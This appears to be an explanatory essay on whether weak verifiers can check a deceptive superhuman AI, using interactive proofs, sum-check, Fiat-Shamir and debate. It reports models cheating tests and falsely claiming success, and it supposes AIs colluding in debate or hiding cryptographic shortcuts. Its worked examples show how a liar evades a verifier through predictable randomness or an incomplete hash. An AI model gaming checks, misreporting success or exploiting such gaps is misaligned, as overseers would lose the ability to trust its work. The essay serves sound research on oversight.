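# Can a Weak Verifier Check a Superhuman Deceiver? The Argument from Interactive Proofs and Debate

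## What does the argument claim, and what doubt does it answer?

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which a powerful but untrusted party, the prover, tries to convince a weaker party, the verifier, that a statement is true. Computer scientists have worked on these proofs since the 1980s as part of complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. In the best-known results, a lying prover can almost never fool the verifier, however much computing power the prover has. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have also studied a related method called debate, in which two AIs with opposed interests argue before a weaker judge.

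These results bear on a worry about advanced AI. An AI that knows more than its users is most useful on questions they cannot settle themselves, where they seem to have little to go on except its word. If its aims differ from theirs, it may lie, and a less capable checker seems unlikely to notice. Some sceptics conclude that no check on such a system can be trusted. The reply from complexity theory is that weak verifiers provably can check strong liars. Both sides often state their case loosely, so it helps to start with the strictest form of the doubt.

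### The sceptical argument

Call an AI a deceiver if it is more capable than its verifier and wants the verifier to accept a false claim. The argument then runs:

1. A deceiver can model any check that its verifier is able to run. It can work out beforehand how the verifier will react to whatever it might send.
2. If a deceiver can model a check, it can satisfy that check while lying.
3. A check that liars satisfy as easily as honest parties do gives no grounds for trust.
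4. Therefore no check by a weaker verifier gives grounds for believing what a more capable AI claims.

The best-known writing of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster from machines smarter than people. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI searches through options that people never consider, and that its plans take effect in a world that people only partly understand, so reading a plan does not reveal its results. He also writes that "you can't rely on behavioral inspection to determine facts about an AI" if the AI might want to deceive you about them. He compares the human checker to someone in the thirteenth century who studies the complete design of an air conditioner and still cannot see why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses physical laws that nobody knew at the time.

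Yudkowsky makes a practical claim about plans with enormous consequences that people must get right on the first try. He does not assert the conclusion above. He writes that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle", and he allows that a superintelligence might fail to beat a human in a realm as simple as tic-tac-toe. Generalising his claim, as the four-step argument does, is tempting because none of the premises specifies what is being checked.

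The doubt also applies to AI systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), examines the plan of handing alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) to AI agents. It argues that problems are likely even without deliberate sabotage. Training that rewards an AI for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. The training process thus concentrates errors where reviewers won't find them, an effect that the first premise attributes to the deceiver's foresight.

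They also cite developers' figures from coding tasks that have no solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. The testers could recognise these attempts because they knew that no honest solution existed. The figures are evidence that models will produce work that only looks finished, but not that they can beat a well-made check.

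### Why modelling a check is not enough

The second premise is the weak one, and a simple arithmetic example refutes it. Suppose a prover claims that 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Instead of searching for them, the verifier asks the prover, which sends 83 and 97. The verifier multiplies them, gets 8,051 and accepts. Now suppose a deceiver makes the same claim about 8,053, which is prime. The deceiver knows exactly how the verifier will respond to any pair of numbers, but this doesn't help it, because the verifier accepts only two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,053, and none exist.

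The rest of the subject depends on two properties of this check, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that when the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it. Soundness means that when the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it, except with small probability. That probability is zero for the multiplication check. Checks that use randomness leave some risk of error, which the verifier can usually reduce by repeating the check. A verifier needs both properties, since one that rejects every message is sound but never accepts a true claim.

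Soundness covers every possible prover, including deceivers far more capable than the verifier. The sceptic holds that for every check there is some deceiver who beats it. A proof of soundness contradicts this by showing that, for one particular check, no deceiver succeeds more than rarely, even after studying the rules for as long as it likes.

This check assumes that the verifier multiplies correctly and that the message affects it only by supplying two numbers. A pocket calculator meets both conditions. A person reading pages of prose from a superhuman AI may not, and Yudkowsky's air conditioner example is a warning about this kind of reader.

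### Three replies that people run together

The mildest reply is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. John D. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a large version of the example above, in which someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and publishes only the product. Recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check.

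Complexity theorists make this precise by counting steps. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which theorists treat as a rough test of feasibility. On an input of length 100, an algorithm whose steps grow as the cube of the length takes about a million steps, while one whose steps double with each extra symbol takes about 10<sup>30</sup>. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a verifier can check in polynomial time. "Does this sudoku have a solution?", asked of grids of any size, is in NP, and the filled-in grid is the evidence. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm, a conjecture they write as P ≠ NP.

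Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has built a research strategy on this asymmetry. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) proposed that AI systems should do most alignment research while people evaluate it, arguing that "evaluation is easier than generation". He offered P ≠ NP as the formal case and gave sports, consumer products, job performance and peer review as other examples. He again applied the principle to alignment research in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, used it directly against Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Christiano (2022) appealed to practical experience in research and development, where he finds verification "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

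The conjecture that P ≠ NP supports this less than it seems to. By definition, NP contains only questions whose "yes" answers come with checkable evidence, so the conjecture has no bearing on whether some other question is easy to check. It also doesn't protect the verifier from false answers. A prover can't produce smaller factors of 8,053 because the number is prime, and that would be true even if factoring were easy. The difficulty of factoring only makes the prover's help useful.

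Leike's other evidence concerns people who are mostly not trying to deceive. He notes that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on acceptance 77 percent of the time. That is meaningful, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree about 62 percent of the time, and committees that share a blind spot can agree without being right. Leike concedes that inputs an adversary has constructed may be much harder to evaluate, and gives the example of a malicious AI that plants a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training. A reviewer who has never heard of that trick will approve the code. For some tasks, such as recognising an encrypted picture, checking is also harder than producing.

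A stronger reply is that a verifier can question a prover in a way that exposes lies. This matters because many true claims have no short evidence that a prover could hand over. Take the claim that a very large sudoku has *no* solution. The obvious evidence is a record of every failed attempt, which could be astronomically long. Or take the claim that White can force a win in some board game within 20 moves. If Black has 10 possible replies each time, a complete winning plan must cover 10<sup>20</sup> lines of play. A computer could go through these one at a time, reusing the same modest amount of memory, but it would take far too long to finish.

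PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, since a machine can try each possible piece of evidence in turn, reusing the same memory each time. The central theorem on interactive proofs is that a polynomial-time verifier who asks random questions can check any claim in PSPACE, with a small chance of error.

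For example, someone who cannot taste the difference between two wines can still test a friend who claims they can. The tester secretly tosses a coin to decide which wine to pour, then asks the friend which it is. A friend who is only guessing has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Even understanding the test completely does not help the friend cheat, because the right answer depends on coin tosses the friend cannot see.

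The most ambitious reply adds a second AI. In a debate, the judge may be unable to find the flaw in a lie, but an opponent who is as capable as the liar and wants to win can find it and point it out. With ideal play on both sides, debate, like an interactive proof, lets a polynomial-time judge settle any question in PSPACE. But an interactive proof is sound against every prover, while a debate protects the judge only if the opponent is willing and able to expose the lie. Yudkowsky expects that sufficiently intelligent systems would coordinate and behave as a single agent, in which case both would be deceiving the judge.

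Someone who says "verification is easier than generation" may mean any of these ideas, and it matters which. Leike's principle is an observation about many tasks, and he allows exceptions. The theorems on interactive proofs hold without exception under their conditions, but they apply only to mathematically stated problems. Debate is the only one of these ideas designed for questions that a human must judge, and it requires the most from the AIs involved.

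### Refuting the sceptic and being able to rely on an adviser

The sceptical argument's conclusion is universal, so one counterexample is enough to show that it is false as stated. The multiplication check is such a counterexample. It is complete and sound, a weak verifier can run it, and it gives grounds for believing a claim about factors from any source. This refutation doesn't need an advanced theorem.

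The sceptic can concede this with almost no damage to their case, since few people want to consult a superhuman adviser about 8,053. The more careful position is that no sound check works for the questions that matter, which is close to Yudkowsky's view. He argues that an output powerful enough to keep others from building a dangerous AI will draw on facts about the world that people do not know, so people cannot check it first. Christiano calls this claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". Neither has much direct evidence. Christiano states most of his disagreements without argument, and the experience he cites is of people checking other people's work. Leike remains hopeful, but Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that he conceded in January 2026 that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because current models are not really superhuman.

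A sound check is possible for some useful questions. Leike's example is an AI that proves theorems. Even if nobody understands how the AI finds its proofs, a simple program can check each proof line by line and reject any false step. The same technique can establish properties of software, if someone has stated them formally.

Even there, the check supports belief in the claim but doesn't make the prover any more trustworthy. Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, distinguishes verification that focuses on an output from verification that focuses on the process that produced it. The sound checks described here verify outputs, but much of what people want to know about an AI adviser concerns the adviser's own aims and how it will behave once the stakes are higher.

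Bowkis and colleagues expect checking to fail on that sort of question. They place research tasks on a scale from crisp, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer, to fuzzy, where reasonable experts may differ. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. Their main example is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not pursuing a hidden objective. Making that estimate requires judging how far laboratory tests predict behaviour in the world, then combining many results whose errors may have a common cause. If ten independent tests each miss a dangerous model one time in ten, all ten will miss it one time in ten billion. If they share a single blind spot, all ten will miss it one time in ten. A verifier could check each test correctly but, by wrongly assuming the tests are independent, underestimate the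 chance that they all miss the model by a factor of a billion. Bowkis and colleagues warn that existing debate protocols may not work here because they lack a good way to aggregate correlated evidence.

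## How can a weak verifier catch a much stronger liar?

Most claims don't come with evidence as short as a pair of factors, so the verifier has to question the prover. The main technique for doing this is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990. The prover claims to know the total of an enormous number of terms that all come from one formula. The verifier can check the total by evaluating the formula only once, without adding up the terms.

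### A lie worked through by hand

Suppose a liar claims that the values of g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3, summed over every choice of x and y from 0 and 1, total 17. The four values are 3, 3, 4 and 6, so the true total is 16. The verifier could add four terms itself, but the protocol works the same way for a formula with 100 variables, where the sum has 2<sup>100</sup> terms, about 10<sup>30</sup>.

Both parties do their arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101, so 60 + 50 = 9. That leaves 101 possible numbers, from 0 to 100. Because 101 is prime, the usual rules of algebra still hold, including division by anything except zero.

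The verifier first asks the prover to sum g over y only, leaving x as an unknown, X. The honest reply is g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = (X + 3) + (3X + 3) = 4X + 6. The verifier tests any reply by setting X to 0 and then to 1 and checking that the two values add up to the claimed total. For the honest reply, the values are 6 and 10, which add up to 16. A liar who has claimed 17 therefore can't send 4X + 6 and needs a different line, such as 5X + 6, whose values are 6 and 11.

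Now the verifier draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and puts it into the liar's line, which gives 41. The liar then has to defend a new claim about two terms instead of four, that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 41. This claim is also false, because the true sum is 34.

The second round follows the same steps as the first. The honest message would be g(7, X) = 14X + 10, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 34, and the liar needs 41, so it sends 21X + 10 instead. The verifier draws 3, and the liar's line gives 73. No unknowns remain, so the verifier works out g(7, 3) itself, gets 42 + 7 + 3 = 52, and rejects the claim.

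| Stage | Truth | Liar's version |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 16 | 17 |
| First message | 4X + 6 | 5X + 6 |
| Value after the draw of 7 | 34 | 41 |
| Second message | 14X + 10 | 21X + 10 |
| Value after the draw of 3 | 52 | 73 |

### The liar's chance of escape

In the first round, the liar could have sent any line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 17. Every such line differs from the true line, 4X + 6, and two different lines meet at one point at most, so at most one of the 101 possible draws makes their values match. (For 5X + 6, that draw is 0.) If that draw comes up, the liar is left defending a true statement and can answer honestly from then on. Otherwise it enters the second round with a false claim, and again at most one draw in 101 can save it. Its chance of escape is therefore at most 2/101, or about 2 percent, whatever it sends.

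The general bound comes from the same argument. Suppose the formula has v variables, no variable appears with a power higher than d, and the parties calculate modulo a prime q. The prover's messages are then polynomials of degree at most d. Two different polynomials of that degree agree at no more than d points, because their difference can equal zero at most d times. In each of the v rounds, at most d of the q values the verifier might draw let the lie survive, so the liar's total chance of escape is at most vd/q.

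The verifier can make this bound tiny with little extra work by choosing a larger prime. With 100 variables, powers up to 3 and the prime 2<sup>61</sup> − 1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10<sup>−16</sup>. The verifier reads 100 messages of four numbers each and evaluates the formula once, instead of the 10<sup>30</sup> times needed to add up the terms.

The protocol works because two different low-degree polynomials can agree at only a few points. A liar who changes the total by 1 must therefore use a polynomial that is wrong almost everywhere, and the verifier can find the error by checking almost any point.

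### What the guarantee depends on

The derivation assumes no limit on the liar's intelligence or computing power. The liar can work out in advance how the exchange will go after each of the 101 draws, as the first premise of the sceptical argument supposes, but this doesn't help because no line works for more than one draw.

A liar that knew the verifier's draw in advance could get a false total accepted. Suppose it knows the verifier will draw 7. It needs a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 17 and whose value at 7 is the true one, 34. Those two conditions determine the line 35X + 92. Modulo 101, the line gives 92 and 26 at 0 and 1, which add up to 118, or 17. At 7 it gives 337, or 34. The line passes the verifier's check, the liar sends the honest 14X + 10 in the second round, and the verifier accepts the false total of 17 whatever it draws next.

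So the draws must be unpredictable, and the verifier must make new ones for every exchange. An AI that wrote the verifier's random-number generator, or had seen the verifier use 7 before, could escape this way. The verifier doesn't have to keep a draw secret once the prover has sent its line. The tester's coin had to stay hidden in the wine test, but in sum-check the verifier announces each number. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that verifiers who show their coins can check everything that verifiers with hidden coins can.

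The order of the messages matters for the same reason. A liar who could change its first line after hearing "7" would switch to 35X + 92.

The verifier also has to do its arithmetic correctly, including checks that look like formalities, such as confirming that each message is a line. If the verifier accepted powers of X up to 100, the liar could construct a polynomial that matches 4X + 6 everywhere except at 0, where it equals 7 instead of 6. Its values at 0 and 1 would add up to 17, and 100 of the 101 possible draws would leave the liar with a true claim to defend. A bug that skipped this one check would therefore raise the liar's chance of escape from 2 percent to 99 percent.

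Finally, the parties need an exact statement of the claim before they begin. In the last step, the verifier calculates g(7, 3), which it can do only if someone has written g down. Nobody has such a formula for whether a contract is fair or a drug is worth taking.

### From a sum to every problem in PSPACE

Sums of this kind matter because questions of logic can be turned into them. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "a and b" becomes ab, "not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. Adding up a + b − ab over the four combinations gives 3, which is the number of ways to make "a or b" true. Any logical formula becomes a polynomial by these rules, and the sum of its values counts its solutions. A formula can express the rules of a giant sudoku, so a prover who says that the puzzle has no solution is claiming a total of 0. Sum-check tests that claim without the astronomically long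 record of failed attempts. (The modulus must be larger than the greatest possible count, or a positive total might wrap around to 0.)

Games need one more idea, a way to keep the degree of the polynomials low. "White can force a win" means that White has a move such that, for every reply, White has another move, and so on. If each choice is between two options, "for every" becomes the product of the two values, and "there is" becomes the same expression as "or". Each of these steps can double the degree. After 40 steps, a polynomial could have degree 2<sup>40</sup>, about a trillion, and the messages would be too long for the verifier to read. The standard proof avoids this by replacing x², x³ and all higher powers with x. This doesn't change the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, where every power of x equals x, and extra rounds let the verifier check that the prover made the replacements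 honestly.

Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, and László Babai proposed a similar model that year. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed in 1990 that a verifier could check the number of solutions to a logical formula. Adi Shamir soon extended their method to every problem in PSPACE. Theorists write the result as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier.

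The equation also means that a single prover can't convince a polynomial-time verifier of anything outside PSPACE, however the verifier designs its questions. This is because a machine with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation between the two, one at a time, and work out the best prover's chance of success.

Without randomness, a verifier can check no more by questioning a prover than by reading a written proof. The prover could foresee every question and write out the entire conversation in advance, so the verifier could check only claims in NP. The sceptic is therefore partly right about predictable verifiers, although they can still be sound, as the multiplication check is.

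As with factoring, soundness doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but the prover's usefulness does. Nobody has proved that PSPACE contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. Almost all complexity theorists believe it does, and this would follow from P ≠ NP.

### Proofs that a real AI could produce

Shamir's theorem also allows the honest prover unlimited computation. In a sum-check with 100 variables, an honest prover may have to add up 10<sup>30</sup> terms to write its first message, which no AI will ever do. If a superhuman adviser can't carry out the honest prover's part, the verifier can't use the protocol to confirm the adviser's true claims, even though a lying adviser would still fail.

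Researchers have therefore looked for "doubly-efficient" proofs, in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier is more efficient still (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026, *How to Avoid Debate*). These proofs were originally meant for delegated computation, in which someone has an outside computer run a long program and wants to check the answer without rerunning it.

The best-known protocol of this type is GKR, named after Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. It treats a computation as a stack of layers, with the inputs at the bottom and each layer adding or multiplying numbers from the layer below. The prover runs the program and announces the output. Any value in the top layer is a sum over values in the layer beneath, so the two parties run a sum-check on it, which leaves the prover with a claim to defend about the next layer at a random point. They run another sum-check on that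 claim, and continue down until the claim concerns only the inputs, which the verifier has and can check itself. To get away with a false output, the prover has to pass the checks at every layer.

Suppose a computation has 1,000 layers with about a million operations in each. GKR needs roughly 40 rounds of sum-check per layer, so the verifier checks about 40,000 short messages from the prover instead of redoing a billion operations. This works only if the connections between layers follow a regular pattern that the verifier can calculate quickly. The verifier also saves little work when every step of the program waits for the previous one, because the program then has as many layers as steps.

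A weak verifier is thus protected against any liar when it checks a claim such as "this program, run on this data, outputs 12", and an honest AI can feasibly do the computation needed to prove such a claim. Chen and colleagues point out that the classical results require a computation with an exact mathematical definition.

### Proofs that hold only against limited liars

GKR and sum-check have statistical soundness, which means they protect the verifier from every possible prover. Other protocols have only computational soundness, which means they protect the verifier from provers with limited computing power, assuming that some mathematical problem is too hard for those provers to solve. Cryptographers often call these protocols "arguments" to distinguish them from proofs. Arguments are much shorter than proofs, and most systems in practical use are arguments.

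Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) illustrates the idea with a professor who doesn't want to grade 100 homework problems. The student locks each answer in a box, the professor draws 10 numbers from a hat, and the student opens those 10 boxes. The sample is fair because the student locked the boxes before the draw, but it is a weak check. A student with 20 wrong answers passes about 10 percent of the time, and a student with one wrong answer passes 90 percent of the time. The check is therefore inadequate when a single error makes the whole claim false.

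Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol fixes both weaknesses. It lets the verifier check any claim in NP, even when the evidence would be too long for it to read.

1. The prover rewrites its evidence as a probabilistically checkable proof, a redundant format in which any attempt to prove a false claim contains errors throughout. A few random spot checks are then likely to hit one.
2. The verifier chooses a hash function, a procedure that turns data of any length into a short string that looks random, and sends it to the prover. The prover hashes the entries of its proof in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one string remains. It sends this string, called the root, to the verifier.
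3. The verifier draws random positions in the proof.
4. The prover reveals the entries at those positions, along with the hashes that connect each one to the root. The verifier recalculates the hashes and checks the entries.

The root serves the same purpose as the locked boxes. For a proof with a billion entries, it might be 32 bytes long, and opening one entry takes 30 further hashes, or about a kilobyte. To change an entry after seeing the draw, a liar would need a collision, which is two different pieces of data with the same hash.

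Collisions must exist because there are far more possible inputs than 32-byte hashes. A prover with unlimited computing power could find them and open every box to reveal whatever would pass the verifier's checks. Kilian's protocol is therefore sound only against provers that can't find collisions in the time they have. If P = NP, efficient methods for finding collisions would exist for every hash function of this kind, and Kilian's protocol would no longer be sound, although sum-check still would be.

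In 1994 Micali removed the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages. In his version, the prover computes the positions in step 3 by hashing the root, then reveals the entries at those positions. It can then publish the root and the openings as a single document that anyone can check at any time.

### Replacing the coin tosses with a hash function

Micali used a method that Amos Fiat and Shamir proposed in 1986. The Fiat-Shamir transformation replaces every random draw in an interactive protocol with a hash of the messages so far. Blockchains rely on it heavily because untrusted outside computers run computations for them, and thousands of strangers need to be able to check the proofs.

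The method gives up the one condition that the sum-check derivation required, which is that the liar can't know the random draw before it sends its message. A liar can calculate the hash as well as the verifier can, so it can check the draw for a message before sending it and try a different message if that one would fail. In the example modulo 101, the liar has 101 possible first lines and 101 possible second lines after each of them. If the hash function behaves like a random draw, about a hundred of these 10,201 combinations will pass, and a laptop would find one immediately.

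The usual defence is to make each attempt very unlikely to succeed. With an error bound of 2<sup>−128</sup>, a liar would need something like 10<sup>38</sup> attempts. This works if the liar can do no better than guess and try again. Cryptographers formalize that condition with the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a source of perfect randomness. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that Fiat-Shamir is secure in that model. But a real hash function is a short, public program, and a clever liar may be able to exploit its details.

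In the early 2000s, researchers designed protocols to be secure in the random oracle model but insecure with every real hash function. Ran Canetti, a cryptographer at Boston University, told Quanta Magazine that "nobody in their right mind" would build a protocol that way, and programmers kept using Fiat-Shamir.

### How to prove a false statement

In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a protocol that people did use. The work began when the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, planned to offer a bounty for breaking Fiat-Shamir when it is used with a popular hash function called Poseidon. Rothblum reviewed a draft of the announcement and found that the foundation's cryptographers didn't know about the earlier failures.

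The three researchers attacked a proof system based on GKR that proves claims of the form "I have a secret input that makes this program output 'correct'". In the Fiat-Shamir version, the prover commits to the program by hashing it, then uses further hashes to decide which parts of the computation the verifier will inspect. The researchers wrote a program that can calculate those hashes while it runs. To do this it needs its own hash, which it can't contain because inserting the hash would change the program and therefore the hash. So the liar supplies the hash as the secret input. The program then calculates which parts the verifier will inspect and sets its internal values so that exactly those parts look right, and the verifier accepts an output that the program never produced.

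The attack works with every hash function, so using a better one would not prevent it. The researchers also showed how to hide the malicious code in a program that does something useful. A homework grader containing this code gives every student the right grade, yet its owner can still "prove" that a set of wrong answers received full marks.

The researchers suggested a fix, and Polyhedra, a company that sold a version of the system, quickly adopted it. A month later, Arnon and Yogev (2025) proposed another in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*. Both fixes require the program under test to be too simple to compute the hash function, which the malicious program has to include. That restriction may be too strict for some applications, and Rothblum warned that blocking this attack doesn't rule out others.

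Experts disagree about the danger. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the vulnerable situations "still highly contrived" and doesn't expect practical attacks. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University worries more about ordinary bugs, since people would have little reason to choose a program with the malicious code inside when a more efficient one exists. Canetti replies that complex code is hard to audit and that an attacker might slip the code in unnoticed. Eylon Yogev believes a thief could use the attack to steal money. Schneier's and Thaler's reassurance is much weaker when the untrusted party is an AI that writes both the code and the proof, which is how many people already work with AI systems.

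Thaler's ordinary bugs have turned up as well. *Unfaithful claims*, from the security firm OtterSec, describes six proof systems that didn't always include the public claim in the hash, which in effect let the prover change the claim after the draw. In the example modulo 101, suppose the formula is 2xy + x + c, where c is part of the public claim, and the hash covers only the prover's messages. The liar sends 5X + 6 and 21X + 10, and the hashes come out as 7 and 3. The verifier's last step compares 73 with 2·7·3 + 7 + c, which is 49 + c, so the liar now announces that c is 24. Every check passes, and the verifier accepts a total of 17 when the true total is 100. With tricks of this kind, OtterSec could "prove" that it had a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

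*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) finds the same weakness in a wider class of systems, in which a program generates the statement to be proved. If the first hash covers the program but not the statement it generates, a liar who controls the program can prepare a convincing proof before the statement is fixed. Variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, have this flaw. Hashing the generated statement instead provably removes it. In both cases the designers broke the rule about the order of messages, which is easier to enforce in a conversation than with a hash.

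A general proof that Fiat-Shamir is safe seems out of reach. *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm, Revisited* shows that for many well-studied protocols, the standard type of security proof can't derive Fiat-Shamir's soundness from any ordinary hardness assumption. *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (Guan and Yogev, 2025) shows that, unlike the GKR-based system, Micali's construction can't be defeated by a single attack for every choice of components. Some choices may therefore be safe, but researchers still have to find them and prove that they are.

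### What a superhuman deceiver does to the assumptions

Raw computing power is a smaller worry than a mathematical shortcut that human cryptographers have missed. Finding a collision in a good 256-bit hash function by trial and error takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. A machine that made 10<sup>18</sup> attempts per second would need around ten trillion years. Greater intelligence doesn't speed up trial and error, so a deceiver would need a shortcut.

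AI systems have begun to find such shortcuts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a new attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026), the attack cuts the work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, a small test version, by a factor of about 67 million, from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>. The model worked for about 60 hours, supervised by a researcher who wasn't a specialist in the field, and the work cost about $100,000. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, adds that HAWK had survived two years of expert review and that its designers have since withdrawn it from the US government's standardisation process.

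The attack still takes exponential time, and the full-size versions of HAWK remain impractical to break. Older designs have held up better. The same model sped up an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, but only on a version with seven of its ten rounds. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, thinks the failure to get any further may be the more significant result. Hash functions resemble AES more than HAWK, which is mildly reassuring for Kilian's protocol. Poseidon is younger and has had less scrutiny, and the Ukrainian outlet bin.ua, in *Anthropic використала Claude для виявлення раніше невідомих криптографічних атак*, reports that Claude also improved some methods of analysing it.

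Nobody has proved that any hash function resists collisions. People believe it because capable attackers have tried for years to find collisions and reported that they failed. That record shows little about an attacker more capable than all of them, and a deceiver who found a shortcut would have a strong reason to hide it. Testing the function with the best AI available helps only if the deceiver isn't much better than the tester, or if the tester reports what it finds.

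Unproved assumptions can also fail without any AI. Designers of many hash-based proof systems relied on conjectures about how often a random spot check catches corrupted data, which let them make fewer checks than they could prove sufficient. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved several of these conjectures, and *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured* (Fenzi and Sanso, 2025) showed that a class of systems offers less protection than its designers had assumed. Neither paper forged a proof, but a deceiver who had known earlier that the conjectures were false would have had a head start on forging one. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* reports that the foundation now wants 128-bit security that can be proved without relying on conjectures.

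AI can also help here without anyone having to trust it. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) invites people to use AI agents to raise the proven soundness of one such system. The problem is written in Lean, a language in which a simple program checks every step of a proof, so an agent could exaggerate the bound only by getting a false step past the checker.

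Someone who consults an AI adviser directly can avoid most of these risks. They don't need Fiat-Shamir, which is for provers who must convince people who aren't present, because they can roll dice to choose their challenges during the exchange. If the claim concerns a computation that suits GKR, they don't need a hash function either, and no mathematical discovery by the AI will help it lie. The conversation will be longer, though, because GKR needs a set of rounds for every layer of the computation, while Kilian's protocol takes four messages however long the evidence is.

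## Does the guarantee survive when the check depends on human judgement?

In the last step of sum-check, the verifier evaluated the formula at x = 7 and y = 3, although the original question used only the values 0 and 1. This is easy with a written formula, but it doesn't work when the answers come from a person.

Suppose a lawyer decides whether a fee clause is fair from two facts, whether the customer had notice of the fee (x) and whether the contract caps it (y), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The lawyer can rule on all four cases. But to run sum-check on a claim about these rulings, the verifier would also need a value for a case such as x = 7, y = 3, which has no legal meaning, so the lawyer can't rule on it. The verifier could instead calculate the value from the only polynomial without squares or higher powers that fits the four rulings. If r(x, y) is the lawyer's ruling, the polynomial's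 value at (7, 3) is 12r(0, 0) − 14r(1, 0) − 18r(0, 1) + 21r(1, 1). Every ruling affects this value, so the verifier has to collect all four. With 100 facts it would have to collect 2<sup>100</sup> rulings, so sum-check would not reduce its work.

Code doesn't have this problem because each small step has its own polynomial, such as ab for "a and b", so the verifier can evaluate the steps in order on inputs such as 7 and 3. The verifier can't do this for a lawyer's judgement because nobody has a list of its steps. Asking the lawyer to guess wouldn't help, since sum-check is sound only if the values at all the points come from one low-degree polynomial, and guesses about meaningless cases wouldn't fit one.

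A neural network trained to imitate the lawyer does consist of known steps, so an AI could use GKR to prove what the network would answer. But the proof would not show that the lawyer would agree, and a deceiver would look for clauses on which the network and the lawyer disagree.

### Oracles and relativizing results

Complexity theorists model this situation with an oracle, a source of answers that the parties can query but not inspect. The oracle could be a lawyer, a database or a laboratory experiment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an AI that uses medical records to assess whether an employee is fit to work at heights. The check depends on a physician's answers about those records.

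A theorem relativizes if it still holds when all parties can query the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativize: in 1988 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle for which some claims of the form "this puzzle has no solution" have no interactive proof. Later work showed that IP = PSPACE fails for almost every random oracle.

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) concludes that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize", as Chen and colleagues quote it. The team reasons that the verifiers in AI safety are people, who resemble oracles because others can ask them questions but can't read them as a circuit or extend their judgement to numbers like 7 and 3.

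This is a rule of thumb, and its history is a reason for some caution. Many researchers took the 1988 result as a sign that claims of this form had no interactive proofs even without an oracle. Two years later, Fortnow and his co-authors found such proofs by using the code that an oracle hides. The rule also doesn't apply to claims that a program can check without human help. But for claims that depend on human judgement, sum-check gives no guarantee, and a replacement has to work with a person's answers alone.

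### Why one false answer can be enough

Suppose an AI claims that a lawyer would find all 1,000 clauses of a contract fair, and the verifier can ask the lawyer about only 30 of them. The lawyer would reject clause 417, but the AI records the lawyer's answer on that clause as "fair" and otherwise behaves as an honest prover would. Its messages are therefore identical to those an honest prover would send if every clause were fair. A complete protocol must accept that honest prover, so the verifier can catch the AI only by asking about clause 417. If the bad clause is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, the verifier has a 3 percent chance of finding it with 30 questions.

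The liar in this example doesn't need to be clever, and asking it better questions doesn't help, because it can answer every question as the honest prover would.

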